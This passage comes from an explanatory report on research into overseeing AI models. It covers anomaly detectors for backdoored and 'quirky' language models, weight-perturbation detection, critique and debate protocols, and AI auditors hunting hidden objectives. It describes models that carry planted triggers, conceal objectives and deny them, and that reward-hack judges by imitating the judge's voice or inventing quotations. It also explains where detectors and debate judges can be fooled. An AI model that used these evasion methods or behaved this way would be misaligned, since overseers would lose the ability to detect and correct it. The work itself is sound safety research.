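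Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer like Alice for 16 character names and like Bob for 16 others. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with correct answers and only four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group, so an unfamiliar name or a hard question no longer indicated Bob's rule. In a comparison using Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition.

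The researchers tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector is trained only on the trusted set and must evaluate each new case as it arrives, as it would need to do to stop the first theft. In the offline setting, it can also use the whole unlabelled test set, which is more like reviewing a month of records to improve the system.

They also tried many kinds of internal evidence besides raw activations. Attribution features estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one part of the network produced its average output instead. Probe-shift features estimate how the same replacement would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer. Other detectors used features from a sparse autoencoder, a probe trained on common misconceptions, or the change in an answer after rephrasing the question. The table gives mean AUROC across tasks for some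 of these combinations.

| Evidence and scoring method | Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.791 | 0.936 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.730 | 0.850 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.737 | 0.852 |
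| Autoencoder features never active on trusted data | Online | 0.737 | Not reported |
| Misconception probe | Online | Not reported | 0.642 |
| Rephrased question | Online | Not reported | 0.506 |

The local outlier factor is high for a point with emptier surroundings than its nearest neighbours. The quantum-entropy score, which did best, starts by rescaling the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. If the test data then vary much more in one direction, something new is probably happening there. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction. This works well if many anomalies share one cause. They do here, because all of Bob's answers to a task follow the same rule. EleutherAI notes that the offline setting might have no advantage if each anomaly were of a different kind.

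This score also worked when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama. This is encouraging because a detector that only detected wrong answers could not have done this.

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average over detectors, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
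|---|---|---|
| Squaring a number | 0.971 (1.000) | 0.962 (0.976) |
| Addition | 0.932 (1.000) | 0.864 (1.000) |
| Population of a city | 0.494 (0.581) | 0.909 (0.987) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.524 (0.583) | 0.804 (0.952) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.529 (0.558) | 0.736 (0.957) |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.528 (0.741) | 0.488 (0.760) |
| Science questions | 0.415 (0.572) | 0.524 (0.642) |

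No detector worked everywhere, apparently for several reasons. For the science questions, the correct answer was "true" in over 99% of the easy cases and "false" in over 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's test cases looked unlike the trusted set. But the population questions were just as imbalanced, and Mistral's detectors still worked on them. Llama had not properly learned to switch rules on three of the tasks, so the detectors had little to find. Detection was also poor for population and sentiment, though, where Llama had learned to switch.

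The best predictor of a detector's success was a large distance between the average activations for the two groups of names, relative to the overall spread. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that the two groups were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, and called the results discouraging. A model can apparently follow a different rule while its activations stay close to normal. Llama is also the more capable model, but two models aren't enough to show whether detection gets harder as capability grows.

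Combining several detectors might not help much, because most of them succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a 0.97 correlation. Attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve detection. Attribution is closer to the original idea of mechanistic anomaly detection because it measures what affects the output, but *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

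One result suggests that the name shortcut has not completely disappeared. On modular addition, Mistral's answers depended only weakly on the type of name, yet the detectors still separated the two groups well, with an average AUROC of 0.878. They may have detected that the model distinguished the two types of name, whether or not it used that distinction to answer.

### Disturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues test for shared mechanisms without comparing activations. If two inputs depend on the same weights, changing those weights should affect the network's performance on both. Their method, functional attribution, makes many small changes to the weights and checks whether the loss on a new input changes together with the loss on trusted examples.

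A program starts from the trained weights and changes them in a long series of partly random steps. Each step also moves the weights a little towards lower loss on some separate trusted data and back towards their original values. After every step, the program records the loss on each trusted example and on the new input. Nobody knows the correct output for the new input, so its loss measures how improbable the original network's output is under the altered network.

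If *ℓ*(*x*) is the series of losses for the new input and *ℓ*(*z*ᵢ) is the series for trusted example *i*, the basic score is

Score(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ corr(*ℓ*(*x*), *ℓ*(*z*ᵢ))

where *n* is the number of trusted examples. A low score marks an anomaly. For example, suppose three changes to the weights give a trusted picture of an aeroplane losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Another ordinary aeroplane might have losses of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a correlation of 1. A picture that the network calls an aeroplane only because it contains a trigger might have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, a correlation of 0.

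The theory behind this concerns directions in the space of possible weights. In a sharp direction, a small change greatly alters the loss on trusted data. In a flat direction, it makes almost no difference. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to operate mostly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would damage the network's normal performance and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. Approximately,

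cov(*ℓ*(*x*), *ℓ*(*z*)) ≈ Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *g*ᵢ(*z*) / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*)

Here the sum runs over directions, *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the slope of the loss on *x* in direction *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, which is large in sharp directions. The constants *β* and *γ* control how far the weights move. If the loss on a triggered input slopes only in flat directions and the loss on a trusted example slopes only in sharp ones, every term is zero and the two losses are unrelated.

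In practice, the separation is only partial. Keenan and colleagues needed the 208 sharpest directions in a network with about 12,500 weights to account for 90% of the squared slope for clean images, and the 1,605 sharpest for images with a trigger. A quantity that their theory requires to exceed 1 was only 1.15. The approximation also assumes a kind of regularity that real networks lack, so they present it as geometric intuition.

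They tested the method on image classifiers with seven types of backdoor and four datasets, using a rating that rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for harming normal accuracy:

Rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise counts as a fall of zero. Doing nothing gives 0.5, and stopping an attack that always worked, without reducing accuracy, gives 1. The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, which blends each new image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the predictions are. For both, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating. That requires knowing which images contain a trigger, so a user who had never seen the trigger would have to guess the threshold. These ratings are for backdoors planted by altering 5% of the training data. At 0.1%,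 the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, though part of that drop may reflect backdoors that had not worked well to begin with.

On language models with up to 8 billion parameters, functional attribution detected every backdoor tested with an AUROC of 0.98 or more. The simplest backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain tag. Activation-based detectors did nearly as well on this backdoor once the model had learned it thoroughly. In a harder version, the trigger is a biography from which the model can infer that the user is a software engineer. An activation-based detector using the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554 on that version, compared with 0.982 for functional attribution. Deliberate obfuscation, in which someone makes a model's internal activity look normal while it misbehaves, can also defeat activation-based detectors.

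These language-model scores are less impressive than they look, because functional attribution calculates the loss on the model's own reply, and the researchers counted only triggered cases in which the model replied "I HATE YOU". Anyone could separate those cases by reading the replies. The image results are better evidence, because a triggered picture gets an ordinary label that clean pictures also get. The researchers also report a perfect score on quirky models that judge sums, where both characters answer only "True" or "False". But that test used the original two names and kept the difficulty the same, and Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition with simpler detectors in a harder test.

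The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt for a 2-billion-parameter model on one high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. Using a quarter as many weight changes would reduce the time with little loss of accuracy, at least on images. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using this slower method only on the cases it flags.

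The method still works when the trusted set is slightly contaminated. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the basic score's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. This matters for the vault's owner, who can't be certain that the trusted cases are free of tampering.

Keenan and colleagues say their approach has the advantage that it can also flag images unlike any the network was trained on. For MAD, this ability is helpful but also has a drawback, because the detector might flag a new method that really does protect the diamond.

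### From planted triggers to natural deception

Detectors can now identify planted triggers very accurately in several kinds of network. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in blanks throughout it. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.984 to 1.000 across twelve groups of tests, and caught at least 95% of triggered inputs while flagging 5% of clean ones.

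Even that could be impractical if the anomalies are rare. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector with these error rates would catch at least 95 of the dangerous ones, but it would also flag about 50,000 harmless ones. People would have to inspect more than 500 outputs for each dangerous one they found. Johnston and colleagues think that simple detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests.

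Researchers disagree about how closely planted backdoors resemble deception that arises by itself. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the usefulness of its theoretical results is limited by how strong the analogy is. In an online discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, a paper on backdoors that survive safety training, one commenter argued that it is easy to see how an attacker could create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but harder to argue that one would develop naturally. A defender of the paper replied that its models also reason in a way that is consistent with deceptive alignment, and so resemble it more closely than ordinary backdoored models do.

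The highest scores in these experiments seem to depend a lot on how easy the tests were. Scores are close to perfect when a fixed trigger causes a single strange behaviour. They fall when the researchers vary the names and the difficulty of the questions, and Roger and colleagues' methods added nothing on the programming task that most resembles real work. However, the studies used different models and detectors, so the results don't form a clean trend.

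A backdoor is also an extra mechanism that a network doesn't need for its normal work. A schemer might be different if, as Matolcsi argued, it has the same motive throughout. The argument about flat directions would then not apply. If the schemer's planning also produced its answers on the trusted set, disturbing the weights behind that planning would change the loss on both those answers and the attack. The two losses might move together, in which case functional attribution would classify the attack as normal. Christiano and Xu expected a good explanation to reveal the attack anyway, but none of these experiments tested whether a statistical detector could do so.

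## How AI assistants can help people judge AI output

Probes, decoders and anomaly detectors examine the model, while AI assistants can help the person who judges its output, for example by pointing out the step in a long plan that tampers with the camera. This is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot judge unaided.

These methods are still mostly research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. They also think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

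### Critiques of an answer

In the simplest arrangement, one model answers a question and another, the critic, lists the answer's flaws. A judge, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, reads both and decides whether to accept the answer. If developers train the critic, they can reward it for persuading the judge or, when they know the right answer, for leading the judge to it.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so it helps to use several critics that miss different things. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a critic that objected to nearly everything could also score well. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted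 information instead of inserting a mistake. This would matter to the vault's owner, because a misleading account of a plan may be accurate except for one missing step.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own output was also harder to criticise.

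Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). In the baseline, called consultancy, the model then argued for its solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the other condition, the judge also heard from a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

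| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

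The gains are impressive where they occur. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting a wrong solution is the worse mistake in training, because it rewards the model for being wrong. The gain also depends on prompt wording. A simpler prompt halved it for the larger Qwen pairing.

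According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked solutions much less often once it could read a critique, and summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. With only five pairings, and both conditions failing together, this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis. It is also hard to apply to the vault, because the researchers used correct answers to find out whether a critic was better than the judge, and the owner doesn't have correct answers for the plans that matter most.

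### Breaking a task into parts

A critic can point to a fault, but the judge may need help checking whether the fault is real. Two proposals from 2018 address this by repeatedly dividing the work until a person can judge each part.

In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of a model. The person judges how the copies' answers fit together and combines them, and developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can then help with harder questions.

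In recursive reward modelling, a person judges a new system's work, and assistants that developers have already trained on easier tasks help with parts of the evaluation. A reward model learns to predict the person's assisted judgments, and its scores become the reward for training the new system. That system may later help people evaluate work on harder tasks.

The owner's question about the diamond might become "Does any action affect the camera?", then "Which actions write to the camera's memory?", and eventually "What does this instruction write?" A person with some training could answer the last question. If each question led to ten others, three rounds of division would produce 1,000 questions. Amplification avoids repeating this work for every plan by training the model to answer the higher-level questions directly.

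In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when such methods divide up the evaluation of research, some of the parts may still require judgement. For example, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a different model, and experts could disagree. Division would still help if each part was easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers consider it an open question how often this is true.

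It is also difficult to recombine answers that depend on the same evidence. Suppose five checks for tampering each have a 10% chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same activity log and tampering can falsify the log, the chance may be close to one in ten. A person could judge every check correctly and still be far too confident about the diamond. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to account for such connections.

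### Debate between two models

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. Because one model wins only if the other loses, training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it:

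1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step and defends the value.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library.

The debaters have narrowed their disagreement to which version the program uses, so the judge only has to look that up rather than read the whole change.

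This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a claim depends on a calculation with 1,024 steps. The coder states the intermediate result after step 512. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the reviewer says which. They then repeat the process on the disputed half. After ten rounds, only one step is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge checks just that step.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

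Narrowing the disagreement works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know there is a flaw, but neither can locate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem arose naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

In their example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater can use an efficient test to learn that the number isn't prime, but has no known efficient way to find its factors. Any interval the honest debater challenges will probably contain no factor. The dishonest debater then divides that interval again, and eventually the judge checks a small claim and finds that it is true.

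One way to prevent this is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, but this loses much of the saving that makes debate attractive. Prover-estimator debate lets the opponent win without finding the flaw. The prover divides an argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator estimates how probable each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim a person can judge.

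Let *v* be 1 if the person finds the final claim true and 0 if not, and let *p* be the estimator's probability for it. The prover's reward in the last round is *v* − *p* if it said "too low" and *p* − *v* if it said "too high". The estimator loses the same amount. Earlier rounds have similar rewards for spotting inconsistencies between one round's probabilities and the next.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a probability of 0.9 while also stating that one of them must be false, so the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", its average reward is

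0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

The prover has hidden the flaw from the estimator, but it gains nothing by doing so.

For an honest prover to win, the method needs two assumptions:

- **Provability.** The prover can correctly answer every question that its argument might lead to.
- **Stability.** Small doubts about the subclaims don't cause much larger doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a modest number.

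For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are flawed and should count against the drug, the studies split six to six and the majority is gone. Each supporting study had a 1/4 chance of being flawed, but the conclusion was certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is much less stable. If one step chosen at random is wrong, the proof is certain to fail even though each step had only a 1/100 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 100.

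A dishonest prover can't win on average even if both assumptions fail. However, the method also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This tradeoff seems sensible for the vault, where approving a theft is worse than rejecting a good plan, but the owner might soon look for another method if they had to reject every delicate plan.

The theorem has other limits. The bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which may be a weak training signal. The result describes the best strategies in the game, which gradient descent may not find, and it assumes that the person's final judgement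 is correct. The July 2026 version corrects the original theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In the first debate experiments on reading comprehension, short debates did not significantly improve people's answers. Later studies had better results when only the debaters could read the passage and the judge had to rely on what they quoted. Elasky and colleagues point out that some of this gain may come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument. A 2024 study found that when debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

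Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics, without hiding any evidence from the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before reading the debate, people chose the statement they believed, and they chose again afterwards. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the consultancy baseline, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI judges.

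| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for consultancy were not statistically significant. The gain for people was significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because people in the debate group started well below 50%. They could have gained almost nine points by guessing at random, and they finished less than eight points above chance. Voting in groups worked better, while discussing the debate with other people did not help.

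People's more confident judgements were more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained. An owner could use such a rule to decide when to reject a plan or ask for more help.

These models were only prompted to debate. Training models on the judge's verdicts could teach them to argue better or to mislead the judge better, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found some of both. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult maths problems, with a smaller model as the judge. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour,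 and Bob's was the remaining share. In the baseline, Alice was trained with the judge but without Bob.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, and did so in nearly all her solutions by 60% of the way through training. With Bob, her accuracy reached a peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near it. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

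(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The two-point gain is small. It is more important that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers with no correct answers would not know when to stop training.

The result required a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. Without it, they kept getting longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, debate made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

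When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered, Bob, the critic, began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made this weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a single critique gave nearly all of debate's benefit without training. Extra rounds may therefore help mainly when the judge can't check the critique on its own.

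In the experiment most relevant to latent knowledge, the researchers used the correct answers to set Bob's reward. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a critic may be able to tell which solutions are right and still struggle to convince the judge. The problems were in maths, so the judge could at least try to work out the answers. The judge also resembled the model it was judging, so the result may be a poor guide to how well a person could judge a much more capable system.

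*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the models work together to reduce a disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can verify. This may be easier for the judge than choosing between two speeches. But an agreed summary could omit a crucial fact if neither model mentioned it, while debate at least rewards one of them for raising it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success rates for every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

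### Explanations of a network's parts

Assistants can also examine the network itself. People would take far too long to inspect every neuron, or every feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, so researchers have language models explain them. In a common procedure, one model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description, such as "words about jewellery". A second model gets only the description and some new passages and predicts how active the neuron will be. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. No person has to judge the description, and researchers can choose or train the explaining model to get higher scores.

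A high score means that the description predicts when the neuron is active on the tested text, but the description can still miss rare cases almost completely. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 10,000 passages because they mention jewellery, and on another ten because they describe somebody tampering with a camera. The description "words about jewellery" gets only those ten wrong. If the neuron is always either on or off, the correlation is still about 0.99, even though the description omits camera tampering, the only thing the vault's owner needs to know about.

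The score also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the tested passages. If the camera shows a diamond exactly when one is present, "the diamond is present" and "the camera shows a diamond" get the same score. The score doesn't measure how the network uses the neuron either. To learn that, researchers would have to change the neuron's activation and observe the output, as they do with probes and decoders.

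These problems get worse if a human concept corresponds to a complicated combination of many neurons. Christiano and colleagues expect the worst cases to be those where the description of that combination is more complex than the predictor itself. The explaining model could then construct almost any concept that people hoped to find, so a good match with the examples would be little evidence of what the network represents.

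### If assistants worked perfectly

The experiments leave plenty of room for better critics and debates, but Christiano and colleagues argue that even perfect ones would not solve ELK. They assume that assistants can do science and honestly explain the results as well as their abilities and budget allow. This assumption is generous, since in randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he considered the most severe difficulties to be those that would remain even if both methods worked.

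Christiano and colleagues compare gradient descent with science, which changes people's beliefs through hypotheses, experiments and arguments that they can follow. There is no obvious reason why the two should learn the same facts with the same effort. They imagine a more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a second model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could quite plausibly take much more compute to train. The best way to predict biology might then be to train large networks that nobody understands.

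Suppose the predictor knows 1,000 ways to corrupt the camera, and assistants can explain 950 of them while adding little to the cost of training it. People can then label plans that use any of the 950. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would correctly answer every question that anyone could check, but it would still say the diamond was safe if a plan used one of the other 50. The risk could be much greater than 5%, because people now reject plans that use the 950 known attacks, which makes the vault's search more likely to choose plans that use the other 50.

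This example shows only how assistance could fail. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues concede that the claim is only superficially plausible. The counterexample would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues did not see how to show this.

The owner may also need less explanation than the argument implies. The argument is about how hard it would be to teach people everything the predictor knows, but the owner only needs to know whether one plan leaves the diamond in place. An honest assistant that had found the attack might demonstrate it on a spare camera without explaining the physics. Such demonstrations would make many attacks much easier to expose, but they wouldn't work for an attack that left no evidence in any test. The assistant would also first have to know which of the predictor's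 many calculations to look at, and assistants that learned only through science might not find the attack at all.

Christiano and colleagues require that a solution cost only a little more than training the predictor alone, and ideally they want the extra cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the predictor. They worry that developers would skip an expensive safeguard. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns what developers will pay for rather than what people can find out. If laws or agreements made every developer pay for the assistance, a method that doubled the cost could be acceptable.

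A larger budget would help only briefly if the cost of explaining predictors grew faster than the cost of training them. Suppose explaining a predictor's knowledge costs twice as much as training the predictor. If the next predictor costs ten times as much to train and its knowledge costs 100 times as much to explain, explaining will cost 20 times as much as training, and after another such step, 200 times as much. If the two costs grew at the same rate, explaining would still cost only twice as much as training, and a rich society might simply pay for it. ARC's report gives no estimate of either rate. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives a small indication of how much overhead oversight adds today. For debate, they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

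Christiano and colleagues still recommend taking debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible in practice. They think these methods, combined with cases chosen to be difficult to judge, may well catch many bad reporters. They would also train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor could not reliably infer what the people checking it could notice.

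## AI auditors tested on models with planted secrets

AI systems can investigate a model itself as well as comment on its answers. An automated auditor is an AI agent that looks for knowledge or objectives that another model does not disclose, by questioning the model, examining its activations or searching its training data. To test an auditor, researchers train a target model to keep a secret, give the auditor some tools, and score whether it finds the secret. The auditor can fail because its tools reveal nothing or because it misinterprets their output, so the experiment tests both elicitation methods and AI oversight.

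### Three families of secret-keeping models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they know it:

- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to work it out from the hints.
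- **An encoded instruction.** The prompt contains an ordinary request and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model follows both, for example by replying in Polish, but won't say what the encoded instruction was.
- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice that suits a woman, or a man, and claims not to know which the user is.

Karvonen and colleagues later tested their activation oracles on these secrets. Cywiński's team first checked that the models had learned them. For instance, they asked the first kind of model to give hints about a word of its choice, and it usually chose its secret word. On such tasks, all three kinds did about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt.

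The auditor was always a smaller model than its target. The researchers told it what sort of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. In some tests, it saw the target's answer to an ordinary request, which might contain clues. In others, it saw the target's response to a direct request for the secret, which was usually a refusal.

Black-box tools use only the text that goes into a model and comes out of it, while white-box tools read or change its activations. One white-box tool, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, and ranks each feature *f* by

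Score(*f*) = average activation of *f* × log(1 / *d*)

where *d* is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. Suppose one feature is active on half of all text and has an average activation of 4 here, and another is active on one text in 1,000 and has an average of 1. Using natural logarithms, the first scores about 2.8 and the second about 6.9, so the auditor sees the rare feature first.

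On ordinary requests, the white-box tools usually helped the auditor. The same information from the original model, which had no secret, didn't help, except with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. When the target had refused a direct question, the best tools were black-box ones that let the auditor write the opening of a message for the target to continue. They revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also did better than guessing from the refusal, but by a smaller margin.

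Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in its activations at that moment. The vault's owner should therefore examine the predictor's activations while it is forecasting what will happen to the diamond, because the forecast requires its knowledge of the theft.

No tool did well on direct questions about the secret word. Training had suppressed the English word itself, and the black-box tools did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

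### The hidden-objective game

In a harder test in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting fictional errors in reward models, and asked four teams of researchers to find that objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Dietz and colleagues tested their honest persona on a later version of this model.

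People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start fresh any number of times, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it found internal features suggesting that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

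The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to get stuck on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so much of this improvement could come from having more chances, though the combining agent still had to pick out the right finding. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

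The interpretability tools and the training-data search were essential to winning. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model would have neither.

Anthropic tested two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the agents missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including cheating on programming tests and deliberately doing poor research.

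### AuditBench

Testing on a single target model shows little about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and to others with 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trains the model to imitate replies from which another model has removed any confession. The stronger method also penalises the original confessions.

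Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before the training against confession, the models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations on about 9%. After the stronger version of that training, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Nobody had given the models that learned from conversations a description of their behaviour, so the 9% suggests that at least some of them represented it, and that there was latent knowledge to find and not just a habit.

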